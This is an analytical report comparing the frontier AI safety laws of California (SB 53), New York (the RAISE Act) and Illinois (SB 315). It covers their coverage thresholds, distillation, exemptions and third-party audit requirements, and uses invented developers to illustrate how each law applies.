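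SB 53's language was stricter than the June bill's in some places, so "gutted" is too simple. The June bill required developers to record their test results but not to publish them. The final law requires large developers to publish a summary of the results with each new model and to send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It also lowers the threshold for a disaster from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. However, these disclosure duties don't replace a power to stop a release.

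The sponsors' claim holds for some clauses but exaggerates the law as a whole. New York requires faster reports, more detail and larger fines for repeat offenders. But it omitted California's whistleblower protections, which makes "strongest" doubtful even against that one state. The office is the one large addition. Lobbyists for the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, called it a "first-of-its-kind regulator" in OD&A's *Monday Morning Memo*, but they had lobbied for the bill. Berman and Oberfield thought the office's powers were narrower than the sponsors had hoped and concluded that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

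Industry was content with the result. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the law as "largely" aligned with California's. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction". This fits the view that the companies got most of what they wanted, but the remaining duties may not be trivial, since a company can value having one set of rules even if those rules are burdensome.

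The sponsors' best argument for not accepting the redline is what Illinois did later. In 2026, its legislators wrote SB 315 with New York's 72-hour deadline and its $1 million and $3 million penalties instead of California's terms, and added yearly audits. If Gounardes and Bores had accepted the redline, New York's law would have been identical to California's, and Illinois would have had only one set of terms to copy.

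## Which developers are covered, and how was the line drawn?

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies mainly based on how much they had spent on computing. The amended law, like California's and Illinois's, uses the amount of computing needed to train a model and the developer's revenue. The change spared well-funded startups most of the duties and also left out companies that copy a frontier model cheaply.

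### Compute, cost and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform while adjusting a model's weights. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach it. The threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of models trained with that much compute to report to the federal government, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

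A developer can work out its training compute before training starts, which makes the test predictable. Models trained with more compute have also usually been more capable, though compute is only a rough guide to danger. A company can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, or by having its model do more computing when it answers a question, which doesn't count as training. Outsiders can't easily check a model's training compute because developers seldom publish it.

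Although a model's compute total includes later fine-tuning, a company that fine-tunes another's model doesn't necessarily become a frontier developer. In California and New York, the term covers only a developer that itself "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A startup that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it for a week is therefore not a frontier developer. Illinois's definition is shorter and less clear on this point but probably has the same effect. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models also fall outside New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

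Training cost comes closer to measuring what a developer can afford. Under the New York State Senate's June text, a model normally had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and have a "compute cost" above $100 million to be covered. Developers had to calculate this cost from the average published prices of cloud computing in the United States when training began, so a company could not lower it by negotiating a discount or using its own chips. Only the final training run counted, whereas the Senate's March version had referred to all compute used in training a model, which arguably included failed runs. Each developer estimated its own cost, which gave it some leeway near the threshold.

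The cost of training a given model falls over time. At $2 an hour, those 69 million chip-hours cost about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour, they cost $97 million, so an identical model would no longer have met the June bill's test.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers and a compliance team, but not whether its models are dangerous. The $500 million test counts gross revenue from any business, so a supermarket chain with revenue above that amount would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. The test does not count investment, so a startup that raised $2 billion and sold nothing would stay below the threshold. Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March has only the lighter duties until the following January.

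A company can't avoid the revenue test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary, because the law adds together the revenue of companies under common control. Selling the model might avoid it. Under the June RAISE bill, a buyer that acquired all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties. But the definitions in the three final laws cover only those who train a model, so a rich company that bought a startup's finished model without buying the startup would apparently not be a frontier developer.

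SB 53's sponsors defended using training compute to decide which developers the bill covered. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, they argued that companies training such models were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that the bill would "impose no burden on smaller companies". Wiener had combined compute with training cost in SB 1047, and Gounardes and Bores did the same in New York. California's Assembly privacy committee added a revenue criterion to protect startups. Trade groups objected to any focus on large developers, but accepting that objection would favour a bill that covers more companies.

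### How revenue created two tiers

The SB 53 text of 8 July 2025 had one category, the "large developer", defined by compute alone. A startup with no revenue would have had the same duties as Google if it had trained a large enough model. On 16 July the privacy committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Legislature's analysis. A developer that met only the compute condition then had no duties.

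The 5 September text raised the revenue figure to $500 million and split the category in two. A developer with $300 million in revenue no longer faced the heavier duties in the July amendments, while a startup with $50 million, which those amendments had exempted, again had some duties. The sponsors' claim that the bill placed no burden on smaller companies was therefore no longer quite true, although the floor analysis still quoted it.

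The lighter tier includes the basic transparency report, incident reporting and the ban on misleading statements, along with the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois. Only the heavier tier includes the safety framework, the risk summaries and the civil penalty for breaking the transparency rules.

| Text | Compute | Cost | Revenue | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 | None | None | One |
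| SB 53 with the July committee amendments | More than 10^26 | None | More than $100 million | One |
| SB 53, final | More than 10^26 | None | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | Two |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | More than $100 million | None | One |
| RAISE Act, final | As in California | None | As in California | Two |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | None | As in California | Two |

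New York adopted the revenue test when Hochul replaced the bill's text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that this narrowed the group of companies with the additional obligations. Some summaries overlook the lighter tier of obligations. Andrews, for example, wrote that New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but only the additional obligations are limited to those companies.

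Illinois first considered the test in SB 3312, the General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill defined frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers, as California's law does. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to a procedural committee on 22 May 2026, a day after passing SB 315, which has the same title and also divides developers into two tiers.

A company that grows into the heavier tier gets little time to prepare. Illinois gives it at least 90 days before it must hire an auditor, but none of the three laws provides a similar grace period for the safety framework.

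### Four invented developers

The differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose that each of these developers offers its model to users in all three states and that every duty has taken effect:

- **Alder**, a rich laboratory, has $4 billion in yearly revenue. It trained its model with 5 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $700 million.
- **Birch**, a startup, has raised $2 billion but has only $40 million in revenue. Its model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost $200 million.
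- **Cedar**, a software company with $900 million in revenue, trained a small model on the answers of Alder's large one. This took 6 × 10^24 operations and cost $8 million.
- **Dogwood**, a private university in New York, has $3 billion in revenue from tuition, grants and a hospital. For a research project it trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $150 million.

| | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | SB 315 |
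|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | All duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| Birch | All duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Cedar | None yet | None | None | None |
| Dogwood | Exempt | Apparently heavier duties | Exempt | Apparently heavier duties |

Alder meets every test for coverage. The June bill covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and had "spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on such models. Under the three final laws, Alder is a large frontier developer because it had, in New York's wording, "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars".

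Birch gained most from the change. The June bill would have required it to have a full safety protocol and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while the final laws do not require it to have a framework. Yet Birch's model could be as dangerous as Alder's, since being funded by investors rather than customers does not make a model safer. A company with little income may struggle to pay for compliance, which is the case for sparing Birch, but that case is weaker for a startup that has just spent $200 million on one training run.

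Under the final laws, a developer's revenue matters only if the developer has passed the compute threshold. Cedar's model used about a seventeenth of the necessary operations, so Cedar's revenue is irrelevant. Under the June bill, the same model would have counted as a frontier model, but Cedar would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on such models.

### Distillation

Distillation means using a large model to train a smaller one. A developer sends many questions to the large model, called the teacher, and trains the small model, called the student, to produce similar answers. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute, because it learns from finished solutions instead of finding them in raw data.

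The June RAISE bill treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher model had passed both the compute and cost thresholds, the distilled model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", and training the distilled model had cost more than $5 million. The March version put the $5 million figure in its definition of a large developer rather than its definition of a frontier model, so the later change mostly moved the figure from one definition to the other.

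The $100 million total for developers mattered only to companies like Cedar, because anyone who had trained even one full-size frontier model had necessarily spent that much. Cedar would have become a large developer after training its thirteenth $8 million model.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2024 that computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, just above the minimum New York later set for a distilled model. The following month OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If so, and if the OpenAI model it used was large enough, V3 could have been a frontier model under the June bill. But V3 alone would not have brought DeepSeek under the bill. To pass the $100 million threshold, DeepSeek would have needed 18 models at that cost or one full-size frontier model.

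The clause would also have been hard to enforce. New York's attorney general would have had to prove that a foreign company had copied a particular model, and that the copying had "produced" the new model even though it might have supplied only part of the training data.

Dropping the clause still mattered because the three final laws do not add the teacher model's compute to the student's. A company can release distilled models for years, at any total cost and with any revenue, without taking on any duties, provided no model passes 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's later models may pass the threshold on their own, in which case the clause's absence would not exempt the company.

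American laboratories also benefit, because they commonly sell small, cheap versions of their main models, often made by distillation. Under the June bill, a version that cost more than $5 million to make could have counted as a frontier model and needed its own safeguards. Under the final laws, Alder probably does not have to publish a transparency report for a small version trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it performs almost as well as the original. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but do not require it, and New York's amendment does not include that encouragement.

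California's legislators knew about this gap in general terms. They wrote in an SB 53 finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might require further legislation.

### Universities

The June RAISE bill exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research, so a university that sold access to its model could have lost the exemption for that work. The New York State Senate's amended text keeps this condition but limits the exemption to institutions in New York State, so a university in Massachusetts whose model New Yorkers can use no longer qualifies. The amended text also exempts Empire AI, a partnership of New York universities that is building a shared research computing centre.

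Neither SB 53 nor the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed has an academic exemption. A private university such as Dogwood could be a large frontier developer in California and Illinois if its tuition, grants and hospital fees count as gross revenue. State universities have a better argument that they fall outside the laws in New York and Illinois, whose definitions of "person" end with "any other nongovernmental organization". SB 53's own definitions don't explain "person". The University of California nevertheless supported SB 53, according to the California Legislature.

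Illinois also reduced the effect on research in another way. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes its model available to others. California and New York don't count sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as making it available, and the Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to that list. Dogwood could therefore give its model to scholars elsewhere without publishing a transparency report in Illinois, though it would still need a safety framework.

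The problem is theoretical for now. At the speed assumed earlier, Stanford's 300 specialised chips would take about 26 years to reach the threshold. Universities may come closer to it if states build shared computing centres like Empire AI or California's planned CalCompute.

### Models used only inside a company

Some of the most capable models may never reach the public, because their developers use them for research or to build other models. None of the final laws counts these uses as deployment, so the laws don't require a transparency report for these models.

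Large frontier developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

Birch has neither duty. If it used its model only to speed up its own research, its main obligations would be to report critical safety incidents and to avoid misleading statements. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer and takes on these obligations when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so an incident halfway through the run could be reportable. New York's March 2025 bill would also have required a company to publish a safety protocol before starting its first such run, but legislators removed that requirement before June.

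### Will the thresholds catch more companies over time?

Startups have reason to worry about fixed thresholds. Computing gets cheaper, so an ordinary model may one day exceed a threshold that only a few companies can reach today. Inflation also lowers the revenue threshold in real terms, because none of the laws adjusts it. After ten years of 3% inflation, $500 million would buy what about $372 million buys now.

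Projections support the first part of this worry. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At that rate, the number would nearly double each year from 2027 to 2030. The current number is hard to pin down because outsiders have to estimate the compute used to train most models.

These figures are for models, though, not companies. If ten developers each trained 20 of the 200 models, the laws would cover ten developers. The projections also don't show how many developers will earn more than $500 million. A startup that passes only the compute threshold has fairly modest duties. It will already have written down most of the facts that its transparency report requires. Reporting incidents is more demanding, because somebody has to recognise an incident and report it quickly.

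The objection is stronger for established companies outside the AI industry. For example, a regional bank with $600 million in revenue could train a model for its own use in 2030, when 10^26 operations might cost a quarter of what they do now. The bank would have to publish a framework, report regularly to three states and, in Illinois, undergo a yearly audit, even though its model might be years behind the best. New York's original cost test would have excluded the bank automatically once the cost of the training run fell below $100 million.

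Whether that would have been an improvement depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is more advanced than any other and nobody has yet prepared defences, the thresholds should rise as the frontier advances. If the danger depends on what a model can do, one that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is about as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, and falling development costs are a reason to cover more developers. California's legislators mostly took the first view, since they wanted the definitions to track "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but their finding about smaller companies shows they did not entirely reject the second.

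The main reply to the startups is that legislators can update the thresholds, and each state has an agency to advise them:

- **California:** The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will qualify, and whether outsiders can verify this. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, which would matter if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.
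- **New York:** From January 2028 the new office in the Department of Financial Services must include in its yearly report "recommended updates to this article, if any". Its rule-making power might extend to how developers count compute, but a rule could hardly replace a number that the legislature put in the statute.
- **Illinois:** The state emergency management agency has a similar duty from January 2029. The abandoned SB 3312 had given another department the specific task of reviewing the definitions.

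None of these agencies can change a threshold itself. SB 53's July text would have let California's attorney general do so, but only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general would have had to propose a new law. The attorney general could still have exempted the bank without a vote in the legislature. Under the final laws, the bank has to wait for legislators in three states to act on their agencies' advice. If the projected growth is steady, around 100 models could be above the threshold by the time Illinois's agency makes its first recommendations.

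## Why were third-party audits dropped in California and New York and kept in Illinois?

In 2025, legislators in California and New York included a yearly audit requirement in their frontier AI bills but removed it before the final votes. Illinois legislators kept the requirement in SB 315 a year later, when OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and the two earlier laws had already settled most of its other terms. The Illinois audit checks only whether a large frontier developer has kept the promises in its safety framework, not whether those promises are adequate.

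### California's audits for 2030

The Assembly privacy committee added annual third-party audits to SB 53 on 16 July 2025. The audits would have assessed whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define and publish those protocols "and then they will have to follow them", Bloomberg Law reported.

The committee said this followed the advice on outside assessment from the governor's working group, but the group had mainly wanted outsiders to look for dangers in the models themselves.

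California's audit requirement would have begun in 2030, to give time for what a legislative committee's analysis called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors to grow. Legislators deleted it anyway in the last weeks of the session. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the deletion first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", without naming the opponents. The deletion was probably not meant to save public money, since developers would have hired the auditors themselves.

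A delay of more than four years evidently did not satisfy the opponents. Some may have objected to mandatory audits in principle, and others may have doubted that legislators would delay the requirement again if the auditors were still not ready.

### New York's audits, and a mistake about the final law

New York's audit clause was older and stricter. The State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act, dated 27 March 2025, required large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting when the law took effect or 90 days after they first qualified as large developers, whichever was later.

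The auditor would have checked compliance with a whole section of the bill, including its safeguards duty and release ban, so the auditor would have had to judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. The attorney general could have read the unredacted report on request. But the clause set no qualifications for auditors and did not stop them from owning shares in the companies they audited.

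The New York bill required audits on a calendar schedule rather than before each release, and only for developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. A coalition opposed to the bill nevertheless treated the audits as part of a system of pre-release checks. It called them a significant barrier to entry, especially for "upstart" developers, in a letter published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

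New York legislators removed the third-party audit clause before they passed the bill on 12 June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), the clause had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. It was therefore already gone when Governor Hochul rewrote the bill that December.

Later accounts often say incorrectly that the RAISE Act required third-party audits when New York's legislature passed it. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists audits among the duties in the bill sent to Hochul, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and then removed it.

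New York's final law does not require an outside audit, although other reports say it requires a single one when a developer first qualifies. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, refers to outside assessors only twice, in its lists of what safety frameworks and transparency reports must cover. Failing to hire an auditor is not among the failures for which the attorney general can seek a fine. Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also says that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law".

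The mistake may come from the March 2025 bill, which gave "ninety days after a developer first qualifies" as one of two possible start dates for a yearly duty. New York's new AI office can write rules, but its express power to add duties covers only "reporting or publication requirements", which would be hard to stretch to a compulsory audit.

### Rival bills in Illinois

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the two companies were backing different bills in the state in April 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability when its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the model had helped somebody make a biological weapon. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly".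 The bill did not provide any way to enforce the plan.

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and a terrorist uses its model to release a pathogen that kills 500 people. Under SB 3444, the victims' families would have had to show something close to conscious disregard of the danger to win, because carelessness would not have been enough. The bill's liability shield applied only to disasters with 100 or more victims, so a developer would apparently have been easier to sue after a smaller one.

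OpenAI said this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Two legal scholars criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in other states on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

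Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 required developers to publish a plan covering public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. None of the three state laws on frontier models has provisions this strong on harm to children.

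Legislators passed SB 315 without a liability shield or special liability for harm to children, and the bill leaves existing legal remedies unchanged. Within about a month, OpenAI went from backing a shield against lawsuits to supporting a bill without one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says it "didn't hurt" SB 315 that a key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart. The description fits OpenAI, which endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard and called the strategy "reverse federalism".

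### From announcement to signature

Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026 as part of a package of eight AI bills, according to Shaw Local. The bill already contained the audit clause, which members argued over in committee that day. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor".

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the startup coalition that had also fought New York's bill, objected for another reason. He said the audits departed from a principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. In effect, he was defending the terms that California and New York had already adopted.

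Edly-Allen filed a replacement text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, on 19 May. Shaw Local reported that the week's amendments drew on requests from four sources: the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project (which had also sponsored California's SB 53), Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The main changes were these:

- The amendments set qualifications for auditors, listed what an audit report must contain and let developers protect confidential material.
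- Developers got an extra year, until January 2028, before the framework and audit duties began.
- Large developers would have to file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the state's costs.
- Private citizens could not sue over violations of the Act.

Reporters did not say which group requested each change. Curran had complained that anyone could be an auditor, so the qualifications look like a concession to Republicans. The fees would help the emergency management agency pay for its new work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting confidential material, but so did every other developer.

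Under the 19 May text, if an unrelated company altered a frontier model, the original developer would not count as the developer of the altered version. The company that altered it would have duties only if it met the definition of a frontier developer itself. This provision might have reassured small companies that adapt open models, which Kudon had warned could fall within the bill, but the version the Senate passed leaves it out.

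The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, had considered whether to drop the audits. He told Capitol News Illinois, in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that a working group of legislators had looked into whether enough firms could do the work, and that "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker posted that evening that he looked forward to signing it. He signed it on 6 July according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins.

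### What the auditor checks and who can read the report

Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* describes the audits as assessing compliance "with the law". The clause is narrower than that. In the version the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers:

- whether the developer has published a safety framework on the ten required topics, and follows it;
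- whether its transparency reports and its summaries of risks from internal use are complete;
- whether its redactions are justified;
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk are false or misleading.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor who learned that a developer had reported an incident two weeks late would have no clear duty to mention it, unless the developer had promised prompt reporting in its framework.

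The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no state agency approves the choice. It is unclear whether "financial interest" covers a consulting contract. An accounting firm that earns large fees from a developer for other work could have a reason to be lenient even if it owns none of the developer's shares.

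Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers may require them to read this material on company premises and forbid notes or copies. This protects trade secrets and model security, but it would make it harder for an auditor to compare hundreds of test records or return to them later. The auditor must describe the methods used and the type of information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell if the restrictions badly limited the audit.

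The audit report covers whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of its internal controls. It also names the people who did the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor has to sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

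Illinois officials have no general right to see the unredacted report. One clause grants them access "upon request", but only to the report "with redactions", which the developer has already sent them. A clause in New York's March 2025 bill gave the attorney general the unredacted report, and the Illinois drafters seem to have copied its structure but reversed its effect. They also exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so they apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

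A developer that does not get an audit faces the Act's ordinary penalties. A bad audit result carries no penalty in itself, but it can give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework, which is subject to penalties.

The first audits may not reveal much. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began work that week would have almost no record of compliance under Illinois law to examine. The clause also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

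Developers may eventually be able to comply with Illinois's law by following a federal regime, but only if that regime requires equivalent audits. California and New York offer a similar option only for incident reporting, without the audit condition, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

### A broken promise and a weak one

Alder, the invented laboratory with $4 billion in yearly revenue, promises in its framework that outside biologists will ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens before its release. If the model gives useful answers to more than 40, Alder will delay the release, add safeguards and test again.

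Alder releases three models in 2028. The first two give 22 and 31 useful answers. Staff are short of time before the third release, so they ask only 80 of the 200 questions and get 35 useful answers. At that rate, the full set would have produced about 88, more than twice the limit. Alder releases the model on schedule and writes in its transparency report that it tested the model for biological risks under its framework.

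Nothing looks wrong from outside the company, but the auditor can read the test records and finds the missing 120 questions and the decision not to delay. These are material deviations, and the statement in the transparency report may also be misleading. Alder might redact the scores for security reasons, but it would have to describe and justify the redaction. The attorney general could then sue for breach of the framework.

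Now suppose that Alder had written a weaker framework but released exactly the same model:

| Alder's published promise | What Alder did | Likely audit finding |
|---|---|---|
| Delay release if more than 40 of 200 answers are useful | Asked 80 questions, got 35 useful answers, released the model | Material deviation |
| Delay release if more than 190 of 200 answers are useful | Asked 200 questions, got 88 useful answers, released the model | Compliance |
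| "May" test for biological risks "where appropriate" | Ran no test, released the model | Probably compliance |

The public is in the same danger in all three cases. An auditor could object if Alder's framework left out a required topic, but a limit of 190 does cover the topic. The audit clause requires recommendations only on how to ensure compliance, so the auditor has no duty to call that limit reckless. Outside critics can do so because the framework is public.

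Companies can make commitments too vague to audit meaningfully. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one company's published commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input". Audits could give companies more reason to promise less. But most companies will probably publish one framework for California, New York and Illinois. Because New York requires detail, that framework could give Illinois's auditors something definite to check.

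### Objections to audits

On 20 May, after the amendments, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also called the audit requirement premature because certified auditors, agreed methods and accepted safety standards did not yet exist.

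Supporters reply that the auditor can use the developer's own framework as the standard, so the auditor does not need a general standard of safety. In the Alder example, counting 80 questions instead of 200 takes no judgement. This answer works less well when a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, because the auditor must then either decide what is appropriate, as TechNet fears, or accept almost anything. But developers write the frameworks, so they can avoid most of the subjectivity by making precise promises.

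Linero's point about auditing standards is harder to answer. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company finances, but there are none for checking a biosecurity test. One auditor might read a sample of ten test records and another might read them all, and both could claim to have followed best practice. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, but a developer could still choose the auditor who reads only ten records.

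Kudon called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the bill, which requires audits only of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. A $5 million audit would be less than 1% of even the smallest such company's revenue. Kudon also argued that the revenue threshold will mean less as the AI industry grows, but that is a better argument for raising it later than for having no audits now.

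The shortage of auditors worried supporters too, which is why California chose 2030. Didech pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms as possible auditors. The specialists know more about AI and the accounting firms know more about auditing, so a good audit may need both. The NYU Stern Center argues that a legal deadline will create the supply of auditors, because firms have little reason to train staff for work that nobody has to buy. That seems right, although it doesn't guarantee that the first audits will be good.

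Other critics think the audit requirements are too weak. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed SB 315 but told Capitol News Illinois that requirements such as auditing should be "foundational safeguards" and not the limit of accountability. He worried that modest standards might become permanent. A clean audit could make that more likely if the public took it as proof that a model was safe.

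### New proposals in New York and California

On 15 May 2026, two days after Edly-Allen announced her bill, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which would add yearly third-party checks to the RAISE Act. A matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), followed on 29 July and went to committee. New York's legislature normally finishes its main work in June, so the Assembly bill looked like preparation for the next session.

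Gounardes's text fixes several weaknesses in the Illinois clause. From 2029, developers could use only "verifiers" accredited by the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from working for a developer for some time afterwards. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the full report.

| | RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | Illinois SB 315 | New York S. 10373, proposed |
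|---|---|---|---|
| Start | When the law took effect | 1 January 2028 | Early 2027 at the earliest |
| What the auditor checks | Protocol, safeguards and the release ban | Framework and related disclosures | Framework, redactions and public statements |
| Who may audit | Any third party | A competent third party with no financial interest | The same ban on financial interests; accredited bodies only from 2029 |
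| State access to the full report | Attorney general, on request | No general right | Attorney general and the new office, on request |
| What the public sees | Redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary only |

The verifier would also report where a framework needs "additional clarity and detail". It could flag Alder's vague promise to test "where appropriate", but it still could not object to a limit of 190 answers out of 200. The proposal is weaker than Illinois's law in one respect, because the public would see only a summary. Researchers could learn more from the redacted Illinois reports, depending on how much companies black out.

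Two California measures on who may check AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, were introduced in early 2025. AB 1405, written by Bauer-Kahan, originally required AI auditors to enrol in a public state register and gave people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This addressed Curran's worry about unqualified auditors, but the bill did not require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so it could not replace the audit requirement dropped from SB 53.

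Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, sponsored it. The original bill would have had the state approve private bodies to certify the models of developers that volunteered. A developer whose certified model injured someone would have gained a defence in court. The bill was closer to SB 3444 than to SB 315 because it offered protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety measures. But an outside body would have had to approve those measures, whereas SB 3444 let the developer write its own plan and did not provide for anyone to enforce it.

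Illinois's compulsory audit covers every large frontier developer, including careless ones that could ignore a voluntary certificate. But the auditor can only check a company against what it promised, whereas a certifying body can set its own requirements and refuse companies that fall short.

### Why the clause survived in Illinois

The delayed start helped legislators answer the complaint that auditors were not ready, but the delay alone can't explain much about why Illinois kept audits. Illinois gave companies about 19 months from the bill's passage, and California dropped its clause even though it would have given them more than four years.

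The lopsided votes don't explain the difference either. California's privacy committee approved the audits with no votes against, yet they were removed within two months. Bipartisan support did matter in Illinois, where Senate Republicans asked for changes to the bill rather than simply opposing it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the bill's sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan". If the auditor qualifications were a response to Curran's complaint, the bargaining in Illinois strengthened the audit clause instead of removing it.

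The earlier laws gave the Illinois sponsors a bigger advantage. In California and New York, legislators were also fighting over penalties, whistleblowers, incident reports and the definition of a covered company, so sponsors could give up the audits to protect other provisions. By May 2026 most of those terms were law in both states. The audits were therefore the main new burden in the Illinois bill, and its sponsors had less reason to give them up. But the earlier laws also helped opponents of the audits, because Kudon could argue that audits would undermine a common standard the industry already accepted.

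Support from OpenAI and Anthropic probably made the most difference. The trade groups opposed audits in Illinois much as they had opposed SB 53. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after legislators removed its audits, and OpenAI was at that time asking California to accept compliance with federal standards. In Illinois both companies supported a bill that contained audits from the day of its announcement. Opponents have difficulty persuading legislators that a duty is unworkable when two of the largest companies that would bear it are testifying for the bill.

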